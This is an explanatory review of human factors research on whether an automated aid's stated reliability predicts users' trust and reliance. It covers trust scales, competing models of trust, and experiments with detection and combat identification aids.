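# Whether stated reliability predicts trust in an automated system, and what explaining its failures changes

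## What reliability, trust and reliance mean, and how each is measured

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns people who get help from a system that is sometimes wrong, such as a pilot with an autopilot, a plant operator with an alarm, or a doctor with a program that reads scans. Such systems often come with a figure for how often they are right. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether a higher figure brings more trust and whether more trust brings more use, at first with alarms and process control and lately with AI advice. Their results are hard to interpret because people use "reliability", "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably in everyday speech, and quite often in research papers too.

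One experimental task shows the differences. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students looked at about 200 photographs of the ground at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, each for about three quarters of a second. About half contained one soldier, in camouflage of varying effectiveness. After each photograph, a computer aid displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The experimenters said that the aid scanned each picture for contrasts that suggested a human being. After seeing the aid's answer, the student decided, with no time limit, whether a soldier had been there.

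Suppose the experimenters tell one of these students that the aid is right 90% of the time. This is the aid's *stated reliability*. If the aid is wrong on four of the first twenty photographs, its *observed reliability* for this student is 80%. The student may estimate that it is right only 70% of the time, perhaps because the four mistakes were memorable, or because the student mistook some correct verdicts for errors. This estimate is *perceived reliability*. *Trust* is the student's attitude to the aid, roughly whether it seems worth depending on when a picture was shown too briefly to make out. *Reliance* is acting on the aid's verdict, such as answering "present" because the aid did.

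### Why an attitude and a behaviour need different measures

The most widely used definition of trust in a machine comes from Lee and See's review of the field, *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as a person's attitude that some agent will help them reach their goals when they face uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty means that the user cannot simply check the answer, and vulnerability means that the user has something to lose. Vulnerability is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. In one version of the soldier task, students stood to gain $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer, far less than a pilot has at stake.

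Lee and See place trust between a person's beliefs about a system and the intention to use it, and treat reliance as the behaviour that may follow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A researcher who inferred trust from use would underestimate the operator's trust and overestimate the reluctant user's.

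Researchers therefore need to measure trust, an attitude, by asking people about it, and reliance, a behaviour, by observing it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, argue that a study which records only behaviour has not measured trust. Many researchers still infer trust from behaviour alone. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists several papers that treat one as a stand-in for the other, and some authors call the behaviour "demonstrated trust", which blurs the distinction.

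### Asking people

According to Patton, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), found more than 30 measures of trust. Researchers most often use a questionnaire from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998). Users rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system".

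Jian and colleagues built the scale from a list of words related to trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped sort and extend the list, 120 people from the university rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust, and another group judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers then grouped the words into clusters and wrote a statement for each cluster. None of the participants used a machine in these studies. Jian and colleagues called for validating the scale against behaviour, in experiments where a system gets worse and both reliance and ratings should fall.

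According to expert comments in *Trust in Automation* (2025), part of the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University, Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned words into the scale's statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested those statements as questionnaire items. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings.

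Researchers also disagree about whether the questionnaire measures one thing or two. In Jian and colleagues' data, ratings of how close a word was to trust and to distrust had a correlation of about -0.95, so they concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with a trustworthy and an untrustworthy AI and rate them on the scale. A single dimension fitted the answers badly, while separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. The newer result deserves more weight, because people who rate the two words as opposites may still feel confident in a system and wary of it at once. Some researchers reverse the five negative items and average all twelve, while others report separate scores for trust and distrust, so papers that use "the Jian scale" may report different quantities.

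This measure of trust also makes it harder to test whether reliability predicts trust, because its ninth statement is "The system is dependable" and its tenth is "The system is reliable". A user who thinks the aid is usually right will score higher on those two items, whatever else they feel about it. Some of any correlation between perceived reliability and this measure is therefore due to the overlap between them.

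Many studies measure trust with only a single rating, such as "How much do you trust the aid?" This takes seconds, so an experimenter can repeat it often to track how trust changes. Scharowski and colleagues object that researchers rarely check the quality of such questions and tend to use each one in a single study, which makes comparison difficult.

Perceived reliability is easier to measure because it has a unit. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in detection experiments with nearly 275 students, measured it by estimated error counts. A student who thinks the aid made 40 errors on 200 photographs perceives it as 80% reliable. Students' estimates of their own errors measure *self-confidence*, the user's estimate of how well they would do unaided. *Relative trust* is trust in the system compared with trust in oneself on the same task, and it can matter more than either alone. For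 example, a student who thinks the aid is 80% accurate and he is 90% accurate has a good reason to ignore it.

### Watching people

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the user's answer matches the aid's. It overstates reliance, since a student who plainly saw the soldier would have answered "present" with or without the aid. To avoid this, experimenters have the user answer first, then show the aid's verdict, then let the user answer again. They measure how often users switch to the aid's answer when it differs from their first one. Of the 22 studies of AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence like this. The procedure is somewhat artificial, because someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it, and many real aids give their verdict before the user has formed one.

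Whether people hand over the task is a coarser measure of reliance. In the coupon version of the soldier task, the students learned at the end that ten randomly chosen trials would determine their reward, and each made a single choice to be rewarded for either their own answers or the aid's on all ten. In process-control experiments, people can make the decision repeatedly. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant in which participants could switch any of three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time, so the researchers could see what people did after a fault.

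Eye movements are the most ambiguous of these measures. An operator who keeps glancing at the aid or the raw data behind it is presumably checking the aid. Patton notes that researchers sometimes count those glances as a sign of low trust and sometimes as a sign of low reliance.

### When reliance is a mistake

None of these measures shows by itself whether a person was right to rely on the system. *Misuse* is relying on a system when one should not. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Disuse* is failing to rely on a system when one should, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Studies of AI advice tend to use the terms over-reliance, for accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance,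 for rejecting a right one.

Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the probability that the student erred, given that the aid had erred, and disuse as the probability that the student erred, given that the aid was right. The misuse measure has the same weakness as agreement. If the aid overlooks a soldier whom the student would have overlooked anyway, the student's error still counts as misuse.

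*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust, or perceived reliability, and what the system can actually do. A student who believes that a 90% reliable aid is right 60% of the time is badly calibrated, and subtracting gives a gap of 30 percentage points. Trust can't be compared with reliability this way, because no one knows which score between 1 and 7 is the correct amount of trust in a 90% reliable aid. Researchers can therefore show that trust rises with reliability without knowing whether it is too high or too low. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed attempts to improve calibration and concluded that the way researchers measured it often limited what they could say about whether an attempt had worked.

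Calibrated reliance can make people less accurate than following the system every time. Patton notes that people sometimes follow a system at about the rate at which it is right, a pattern called probability matching. Suppose an aid is right on 80% of photographs and a student has no other clue. Following it every time gives 80% correct answers, but following it on a random 80% of photographs and contradicting it on the rest gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. To do better than the aid, the student has to know which verdicts to doubt.

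### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

A detection aid can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a failure to report something that is there (the aid shows "absent" when there is a soldier), and a *false alarm* is a report of something that is not there (the aid shows "present" when the hillside is empty). Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. For example, two aids that each make 20 errors on 100 photographs, 50 of which show a soldier, are both 80% accurate, even if one makes mostly misses and the other mostly false alarms.

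| | Aid that misses | Aid that raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers found, out of 50 | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms, out of 50 empty photographs | 0 | 20 |
| "Present" verdicts that are right | 30 of 30 | 50 of 70 |
| "Absent" verdicts that are right | 50 of 70 | 30 of 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The student should accept every "present" from the first aid and reconsider every "absent", and do the opposite with the second. Both aids are 80% accurate, so the student can't tell from that figure which policy to follow.

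The share of photographs that contain a soldier also affects how often an aid's "present" verdicts are correct. A third aid might be right on 80% of the photographs with a soldier and 80% of those without. If only 10 photographs in 100 contain a soldier, the aid will find 8 of them and raise 18 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its "present" verdicts will be correct. A user who has been told "80%" and then sees that most alarms are false could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the figure was false.

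Researchers who study alarms split reliance into two behaviors. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, like a driver who brakes at a collision warning. *Reliance* in the narrow sense is staying passive while the alarm is silent, like a driver who does not look up because no warning has come. Patton calls the two together *dependence*, while Lee and See call both reliance. The distinction is useful because, according to Patton, misses make people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence, while false alarms make them respond to alerts late or not at all.

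Counting misses and false alarms separately doesn't show when the errors occur. A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, together with its cause or the conditions that bring it on. An experimenter might tell a student that the soldier detector looks for contrasts and that rocks sometimes have similar ones. This *general reason for error* explains why mistakes happen, but after three quarters of a second the student cannot tell which verdicts are wrong. If the experimenter instead says that the detector errs more often in photographs taken at dusk, the student has a *failure condition*, which he or she can recognise and use to discount particular verdicts.

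Whether either kind of explanation helps depends on three links, each of which needs its own test. These are the links from reliability (stated, observed or perceived) to trust, from trust to reliance, and from reliability directly to reliance. The direct link is possible because people may change how they use a system without changing how they feel about it.

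## Models of how reliability, trust and reliance are connected

Researchers disagree about which of these links matter. Some treat trust in an aid as only an estimate of how often it will be right. Others treat trust as a separate judgment informed by that estimate, or think people compare the aid with themselves before they use it. These views imply different effects from stating a higher accuracy figure and from telling users why the aid goes wrong.

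### Trust as a predicted probability

Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed the model with the fewest parts in 1998 and called it Argument-based Probabilistic Trust, or APT. As Dzindolet and colleagues describe it, earlier theorists expected trust to correlate with the reliability a user predicts, whereas in APT trust *is* the predicted reliability, given the situation. In symbols:

trust in situation s = P(the aid is right | s)

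Here P is the user's own probability and the bar means "given".

Suppose that half the photographs in the soldier task show the ground in daylight and half show it at dusk, and that a student believes the aid is right on 90% of the daylight pictures and 70% of the dusk ones. This student's trust is 0.9 in daylight and 0.7 at dusk, and the perceived reliability over the whole set is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 80%. A second student, who knows only the overall 80%, trusts the aid at 0.8 in any light. If someone tells the second student how often the aid is right in each light, that student's trust changes to 0.9 in daylight and 0.7 at dusk, but the average is still 0.8.

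A failure condition therefore fits easily into APT, but a general reason for error hardly fits. A student who already thinks the aid errs on 20% of photographs has no reason to revise that estimate after learning that rocks cause many of the errors, so the student's trust should not change.

APT is hard to test because it equates trust with perceived reliability, while rival models merely expect the two to go together, so a strong correlation between them fits nearly every model. A more informative test would look for a change to the aid or its description that altered trust but not the user's probability estimates. Oduor came close to such a test in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, using a decision aid of high or low reliability whose algorithm participants saw as text or as a diagram. Perceived reliability directly influenced trust, and so did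 presenting the algorithm, in either format. If the algorithm's effect did not pass through perceived reliability, then trust contains something that APT leaves out. A defender of APT could reply that seeing the algorithm changed what people expected in situations they had not met yet, which a single overall estimate would miss. Testing that reply would require asking participants for a separate probability estimate for each situation.

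Lee and See raise a different objection, under which APT could still be right about how much a person ought to trust. They accept that treating trust as a calculation gives a useful standard, but they doubt that it describes how trust develops, because even expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative.

### Trust as a judgment that follows from reliability

Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation, drew on work about trust between people. In papers published in 1987 and 1994, she proposed that people trust a machine when they find it predictable and dependable and have faith in it. Predictability is how well the user can anticipate what the machine will do, and dependability is how consistently it behaves. Faith is the belief that it will also behave as expected in situations where the user has never seen it work. Reliable behaviour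 contributes to these judgments, which produce trust, and trust leads people to use the machine.

Predictability differs from reliability. A pump controller that always delivers 10% less than the operator asks for is wrong every time but predictable, so the operator can compensate by asking for more. According to Lee and See, experiments by Muir and Moray (1996) and by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) found that a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large but constant error. Lee and See also report Riley's finding that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

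These results are evidence against equating trust with the share of outputs that are right. Whether they are also evidence against APT depends on which outcome its probability refers to. The pump controller scores zero if success means a correct output, so nobody should trust it, but close to 100% if success means that the operator gets the right flow in the end. Much of the dispute over whether trust is perceived reliability, or only follows from it, probably results from this ambiguity about what counts as success.

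Muir's model also predicts that trust in a machine develops in the same order as trust between partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. Muir and Moray found the opposite order, with faith important at the start and predictability last. Their operators had read what the automation was for before seeing it operate. Lee and See conclude that there are no fixed stages and that people base trust on whatever information they have. A stated reliability figure fits this account, since users often receive it before they see any output.

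Another prediction was that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly while the system ran without errors. If use follows trust, people should then switch to manual control and gradually return to automation. In Lee and Moray's process-control experiments, people rarely switched at all. This result doesn't show whether trust fell, so it bears on the link from trust to use but not on the link from reliability to trust.

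### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See built their model on Ajzen and Fishbein's general theory of behaviour, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For the soldier detector, the belief might be that it is right about 80% of the time. The attitude is trust, the intention is to accept its next verdict, and the behaviour is answering "present".

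Beliefs about reliability are only some of the beliefs that matter. Lee and See sort the grounds of trust under three headings:

- *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record of being right.
- *Process* is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation.
- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the user is employing it for that.

An accuracy figure is evidence about performance, which is one basis for trust, but people can reason from one basis to another. Someone who learns that the designers meant the detector for open desert can guess, without seeing an error count, that it will do worse among trees. Lee and See expect trust with several bases to be sturdier than trust based only on a track record, and they expect trust to weaken when the bases conflict.

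Trust in this model is partly a feeling. People reason about a system, judge it by the category it seems to belong to, and react emotionally when it confirms or violates their expectations. Lee and See think that the emotion influences the reasoning more than the reverse. A user could thus believe that an aid is right 90% of the time and still distrust it after one alarming mistake. This combination is impossible by definition under APT, so researchers would have good evidence for Lee and See's model if they could show it using a trust measure with no items about reliability.

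Understanding of errors enters the model in more than one place. A general explanation of why the automation makes errors gives operators information about its process. Lee and See say that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and it seems able to do the job. An explanation could therefore raise trust without helping operators identify wrong outputs, a possibility that APT hardly allows for.

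Telling people when a system fails can make their trust *specific*, Lee and See's term for trust that attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the whole system. A student who trusts the detector by day but doubts it at dusk has specific trust. Lee and See distinguish this from *resolution*, which is how finely trust separates levels of capability. A person who gives nearly the same trust rating to a 60% aid and a 95% aid has poor resolution, even if the average of the two ratings looks sensible. People seem capable of some specificity. In the process-control studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. When a fault was permanent, trust declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

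In the model, reliance also affects trust, because people who rely on a system see how it performs. How much they can see without relying on it depends on the machine. The soldier detector displays its result whether or not the student follows it, but an operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller works. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust could therefore end up with very different levels, if one switches the controller on, watches it work and comes to trust it more, while the other leaves it off and learns nothing about it. This would help to explain why individuals differ so much in these experiments, and why trust may not recover fully after a fault is repaired.

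Lee and See list workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation alongside trust as influences on the intention to rely, and they place time pressure and configuration mistakes between the intention and the act. A weak correlation between trust and reliance would therefore not refute their model. A critic would need to show that reliability changed reliance while trust and all of those influences stayed the same. Tests of mediation, which check whether the effect of reliability on reliance passes through trust, are a partial check. Including so many influences makes the model realistic, but it also makes the model easy to defend against almost any result.

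### Comparing the aid with oneself

Dzindolet and colleagues think that no estimate of an aid's reliability can predict use on its own, because the user needs something to compare it with. In their Framework of Automation Use, the standard is the user's own ability. Let A be the perceived reliability of the aid and S the perceived reliability of the user working alone. Then, other things equal, the user relies on the aid if

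A > S

If an aid's perceived reliability rises from 70% to 80%, a user who rates her own reliability at 75% switches from ignoring the aid to following it, because she now does better by following it. A user who rates his own reliability at 85% still ignores it. He may well agree that the aid has improved and trust it more than he did, but his behaviour doesn't show it.

Under the rule, each person's response changes in a single step, but the group average can still rise gradually with reliability, as Muir's model also predicts. If users' self-ratings are spread evenly between 60% and 90%, raising A from 70% to 80% changes the response of the third of them whose ratings lie between those values. An experiment has to record each person's self-rating to tell the two models apart.

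People can misjudge both sides of the inequality. Dzindolet and colleagues say that perceived reliability depends on actual reliability plus a bias, and they propose a different bias for each side. People tend to expect too much of machines they have not used. In one experiment, the instructions warned students that their aid was not perfect. Students who were going to get a computer aid still predicted about 14 errors in 200 photographs, while those who were going to get a previous student's answers predicted about 46. People also overrate themselves. Lee and See cite a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well.

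If one treats each bias as a simple addition, the condition for relying on the aid becomes:

actual reliability of aid − actual reliability of user > user's bias − aid's bias

People who overrate their own accuracy by 10 percentage points but judge the aid correctly will not use it until its accuracy exceeds theirs by more than 10 points. Someone who rates himself at 85% and ignores an 80% accurate aid may therefore be right to do so, or his true accuracy may be 75%, in which case he loses five points by ignoring it. He behaves the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate measure of his unaided accuracy.

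Some of Dzindolet and colleagues' own results fit the inequality poorly. In the coupon version of the soldier task, where students saw the aid's verdicts only after answering, 81% of those who had learned that the aid far outperformed them still chose to be rewarded for their own answers, although A was well above S for any student who believed that feedback. Asked to justify their choice in one of these experiments, only 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt a moral obligation to rely on their own work ("it seems more 'fair' to me", wrote one). The researchers therefore add moral obligation and the wish to feel in control as separate influences on use. These additions are plausible, but they also mean that people relying on themselves when the aid is better no longer counts as evidence against the framework.

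In another study, where the aid's verdict came first, students did not favour their own judgement over the aid's. They erred on 27% of the photographs where the aid was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. This pattern held whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute it to *automation bias*, Mosier and Skitka's term for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking and thinking. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. The two studies differed both in when the verdict appeared and in how they measured reliance.

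The remaining influence on reliance in the framework is effort. Dzindolet and colleagues draw on research on groups, where people try less hard if they think others will get the job done without them. A user who thinks the aid is much better than they are may feel unnecessary and stop trying. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks make it harder to put in effort, so they should increase reliance even when the user's opinion of the aid hasn't changed.

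An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) suggests that effort can matter more than reliability. People performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while monitoring a third that was automated. They relied on the automation too much whether it was consistently right 87.5% of the time or only 56.25%, though they monitored it better when its reliability kept changing. Dzindolet and colleagues see the lack of a reliability effect as a problem for APT and for Muir, and they explain it by saying that reliability matters only when it raises A above S. That explanation is strained here, because it requires that people who over-relied on the 56% system either thought very poorly of their own monitoring or did not notice how often the system failed. Workload explains the result better, because people in a second study whose only task was monitoring did not over-rely.

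The framework includes so many influences that it can lead to opposite predictions. Higher rewards should make people work harder and so use the aid less. Yet Dzindolet and colleagues predict that higher rewards would have reduced disuse in their coupon experiments, meaning that people would have used the aid more. One can reconcile the two predictions, because choosing the aid in those experiments saved no effort. But a result could count against the framework only if a researcher had specified the task in advance.

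The framework has no separate term for knowing why a system fails, so an explanation of the errors can affect reliance only by changing A. Feedback on the number of errors affects both sides of the inequality, and in a later experiment by the same group, feedback showing that the aid was better reduced disuse. The framework becomes more informative when it is combined with APT, so that users compare the aid with themselves separately in each situation and rely on it wherever it is more likely than they are to be right. The table below makes this comparison for three users who know their own accuracy, using the detector that is right on 90% of daylight photographs and 70% of dusk ones.

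| User's own accuracy | Best policy knowing only "80% accurate" | Best policy knowing about dusk |
|---|---|---|
| 75% in any light | Always follow the aid: 80% correct | Follow it by day only: 82.5% correct |
| 85% in any light | Never follow the aid: 85% correct | Follow it by day only: 87.5% correct |
| 75% by day, 65% at dusk | Always follow the aid: 80% correct | Always follow the aid: 80% correct |

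The same warning about dusk leads the 75% user to rely on the aid less and the 85% user to rely on it more. It doesn't help the user who also sees badly at dusk, because the aid at its worst is still better than that user's own judgment. An experimenter who looked only at average reliance might find no effect of the warning, even though it helped two of the three users.

### When trust and reliance separate

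In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir related the strength of the link between trust and reliance to how complex the automation is, how novel the situation is, whether users can compare the system's performance with their own, and how much freedom users have to decide. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* still cites their review and Lee and See's for the claim that trust influences whether people rely on automation too much, too little or appropriately.

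Trust can affect reliance only when people are free to choose whether to rely on the system. If a hospital requires its staff to act on every alarm, a nurse who has lost all trust in the alarm will respond as often as a colleague who still trusts it. People also need a chance to compare the system's performance with their own, because relative trust depends on estimates of both, and someone who has never done the task by hand can only guess how well they would do it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully and when procedures do not cover a new situation. Someone who knows exactly what a simple device will do has less need of trust because they can act on that knowledge.

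An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See describe, suggests that responsibility belongs on the list as well. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller actually ran the pump in both cases. Participants' decision to hand over depended more on trust when they thought they were handing over to a machine. One possible reason is that they felt fully responsible for what the machine did, but thought a human partner would share the blame.

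If Hoff and Bashir are right, the effect of explaining failures will also vary with the setting. An explanation may change a user's trust without changing their behaviour, because the user has no choice, no time or no alternative. This result would not mean that trust is irrelevant to reliance in general. It would be evidence against their account if the link between trust and reliance stayed equally strong when experimenters took away people's freedom to choose, or their chance to compare the aid with themselves.

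### Reliance on the right cases

All of these models were designed mainly to explain how much people rely on a system. Recent studies of AI advice also examine whether people rely on it in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis use *appropriate reliance* to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They argue that neither trust ratings nor simple counts of agreement can measure this ability.

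Suppose two users each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and each accept 80. One accepts exactly the 80 right ones, while the other accepts 80 at random, of which about 64 are right and 16 are wrong. They rely on the system equally often and might give the same answers to a trust questionnaire, but the second user accepts about 80% of the bad advice and rejects about 20% of the good. By this definition, even someone who accepts all 100 recommendations, and does well because the system is accurate, is not relying on it appropriately, because they have not distinguished the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

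The definition is strict. For the user in the table who does worse than the aid in any light, accepting everything is the best available policy, and calling that inappropriate seems harsh. But the definition does identify the benefit that stating a failure condition could bring and giving a general reason for error could not.

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Researchers do not yet agree on what the term covers, and the 22 studies split ten, ten and two among three views of it. Interventions to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who may have had little knowledge to help them recognise a wrong answer.

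## What people do with a stated reliability figure

People have some idea of how reliable an aid will be before anyone gives them a figure. In the soldier task, one group of students predicted that a computer would make about 14 errors on 200 photographs, which implies 93% reliability, and another group predicted about 46 errors from a fellow student, which implies 77%. If both groups had been told that their aid was right 85% of the time, the first would presumably have been disappointed and the second pleasantly surprised.

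The effect of a figure also depends on when people get it. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment in which Dzindolet and colleagues waited until students had finished all 200 photographs, then told half of them how many errors the aid had made. Those students rated the aid's performance more favourably than students who never got the number, whether the aid was a computer or a person. This is surprising for the computer, because the students had expected so much of it that most honest figures should have disappointed them. Probably students who had watched the computer make mistakes had come to underrate it, and the true count raised their estimate. So the same figure could lower perceived reliability before use and raise it afterwards. The better ratings did not lead to much reliance, though, since most students who learned that the aid was better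 still chose their own answers.

### A rifle-mounted identification aid

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of disclosing reliability, using a simulated combat identification aid, a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report on the Canadian defence project that included the experiment, describes the real device. An interrogator on the soldier's gun sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If there is no answer, the target may be an enemy, a neutral person, or a friend without a working transponder. The simulated aid was never wrong when it identified a friend, so participants only had to decide how much to rely on an "unknown" response. The experimenters told half of them how likely an "unknown" was to be an enemy and left the other half to work it out.

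This figure is useful because it enters directly into the decision to shoot. Let q be the probability that an "unknown" target is an enemy. If shooting a non-enemy and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the best policy is to shoot whenever

P(what the participant sees | enemy) / P(what the participant sees | not an enemy) > (1 − q) / q

If q is 80%, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the participant should shoot even if the target's appearance is three times as common among non-enemies as among enemies. If q is 60%, the right-hand side is 0.67, so the participant should not shoot at the same target.

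The researchers could infer how readily participants shot from how often they hit enemies and how often they hit friends, and compare that readiness with the best policy for using the aid. A participant who required too much visual evidence before shooting at an "unknown" was under-relying on the aid, and one who required too little was over-relying on it.

According to Bryant, participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability, and telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. The claim about reliance is stronger because the researchers could compare reliance with a computed optimum. For trust, "appropriate" can only mean something looser, such as higher ratings for the more reliable aid.

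### Did trust carry the effect?

The same experiment also bears on whether believing that an aid is reliable makes people rely on it because they trust it more. Participants who thought the aid more reliable also trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability and their reliance on it "were not highly correlated". Bryant takes this pattern to suggest that trust is an intermediary between belief and reliance.

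The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits others. If belief affects reliance only through trust, and the relationships are linear, then the correlation between belief and reliance should equal the product of the other two correlations. If those are both 0.7, it should be about 0.5. But suppose a participant's trust rating is the sum of an estimate of the aid's reliability and an unrelated liking for gadgets, and only the liking for gadgets makes people follow the aid. If the two vary equally, belief and trust still correlate at 0.7, as do trust and reliance, but belief and reliance correlate at zero. Raising people's estimates would then not change their reliance. A weak correlation between belief and reliance is therefore poor evidence for mediation unless one compares its size with the product of the other two.

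Disclosing the figure to participants changed their reliance as well as their trust, which counts against the gadget story. But this doesn't show that the change in trust caused the change in reliance. A participant can apply the rule above using the 80% figure, at least roughly, without feeling any differently about the device.

In a follow-up experiment in the same project, the researchers varied how participants activated the aid and what form its feedback took. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance. Bryant suggests that such changes in trust may still go on to influence use.

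How a display presents the same reliability figure can affect people's performance and their reliance on the aid. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson showed reliability as either a pie chart or a mesh that degraded as reliability fell, and either merged it with the aid's verdict or placed it separately. Participants told friend from foe better with the mesh, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability display was merged with the verdict.

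### Which figure people get

A designer can state a detector's reliability using any of several true figures. Du and colleagues tested three of them on 60 university students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on one screen while looking out for people in drone photographs on another. They could see only one screen at a time, and switching took half a second. A detector sounded "Danger" if it recognised a threat and otherwise stayed silent. In each ten-second trial, students could earn up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for detection, with faster reports of real threats earning more.

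Every student worked with a worse detector, right on 37 of 50 trials, and a better one, right on 45 of 50. The three groups received different descriptions of the same two detectors. In the table, trust and unchecked silences each have two numbers, the first for the worse detector and the second for the better one.

| What the group learned | Worse detector | Better detector | Trust, 0 to 100 | Silences left unchecked |
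|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% | 53, 77 | 47%, 80% |
| Share of alerts and of silences that are right | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% | 53, 72 | 84%, 91% |
| Share of threats that set it off, and of safe scenes that leave it silent | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | 59, 70 | 38%, 60% |

Students trusted the better detector more, but the kind of reliability figure they received had no significant effect on trust. It did have a large effect on reliance in the narrow sense, which means not checking when the detector is silent. With the worse detector, students who knew that it was right 92% of the time when silent skipped this check almost twice as often as students who knew only its overall accuracy.

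The arithmetic explains most of this. Someone who knows only that a detector is 74% accurate can't tell that its errors are nearly all false alarms and that its silences are safe to accept. The students who learned how it responded to threats and to safe scenes could in principle have worked this out, but they would have needed to know that 30% of scenes contained a threat, which the experimenters didn't tell them. They would then have had to calculate

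P(safe | silent) = (0.69 × 0.7) / (0.69 × 0.7 + 0.13 × 0.3) ≈ 92%

Few people will do that while steering a circle with a joystick. This group checked the photographs most often, did worst at tracking, and had the lowest combined scores with both detectors.

Du and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect on trust. Their single rating scale may have been too insensitive to detect one, or students may have judged the detector by its performance, which was the same in all three groups. The second explanation seems likely, since students learned after every trial whether the detection had been correct and rated their trust after every five trials. The students also estimated the detector's reliability, but the researchers did not report those estimates. Without them, it is unclear whether the group that checked most thought the detector was less reliable or did not know how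 to use the figures it was given.

All three groups got a figure, so the experiment can't show whether a figure is better than none. Du and colleagues review two studies that address this question, with different results. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people work with four drones that identified targets automatically. Participants who knew the overall rate of correct identifications used a better strategy and performed better. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told operators that an automated monitor caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults, and found no evidence that this improved trust or performance. Their comparison group came from an earlier study, which makes the null result weak evidence, and the figures they gave operators were vague.

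### Turning a percentage into a policy

Even someone who understands and believes a figure has to decide how often to act on it. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

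Matching is expensive when people have nothing else to go on, which is why someone who matches an 80% accurate aid gets only 68% of answers right. In general, if a share p of alarms is true, matching is right in

p² + (1 − p)²

of cases. At 75% this comes to 62.5%, against 75% for answering everything. At 25% it is also 62.5%, while ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time.

Of course, nobody would ignore every fire alarm because three in four are false. The two kinds of error have different costs, and answering is worthwhile if

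p × cost of ignoring a true alarm > (1 − p) × cost of answering a false one

When a quarter of alarms are true, it is best to answer them all if ignoring a real emergency is more than three times as bad as a wasted trip, and to answer none if it is less than three times as bad. Neither case makes it sensible to answer a random selection.

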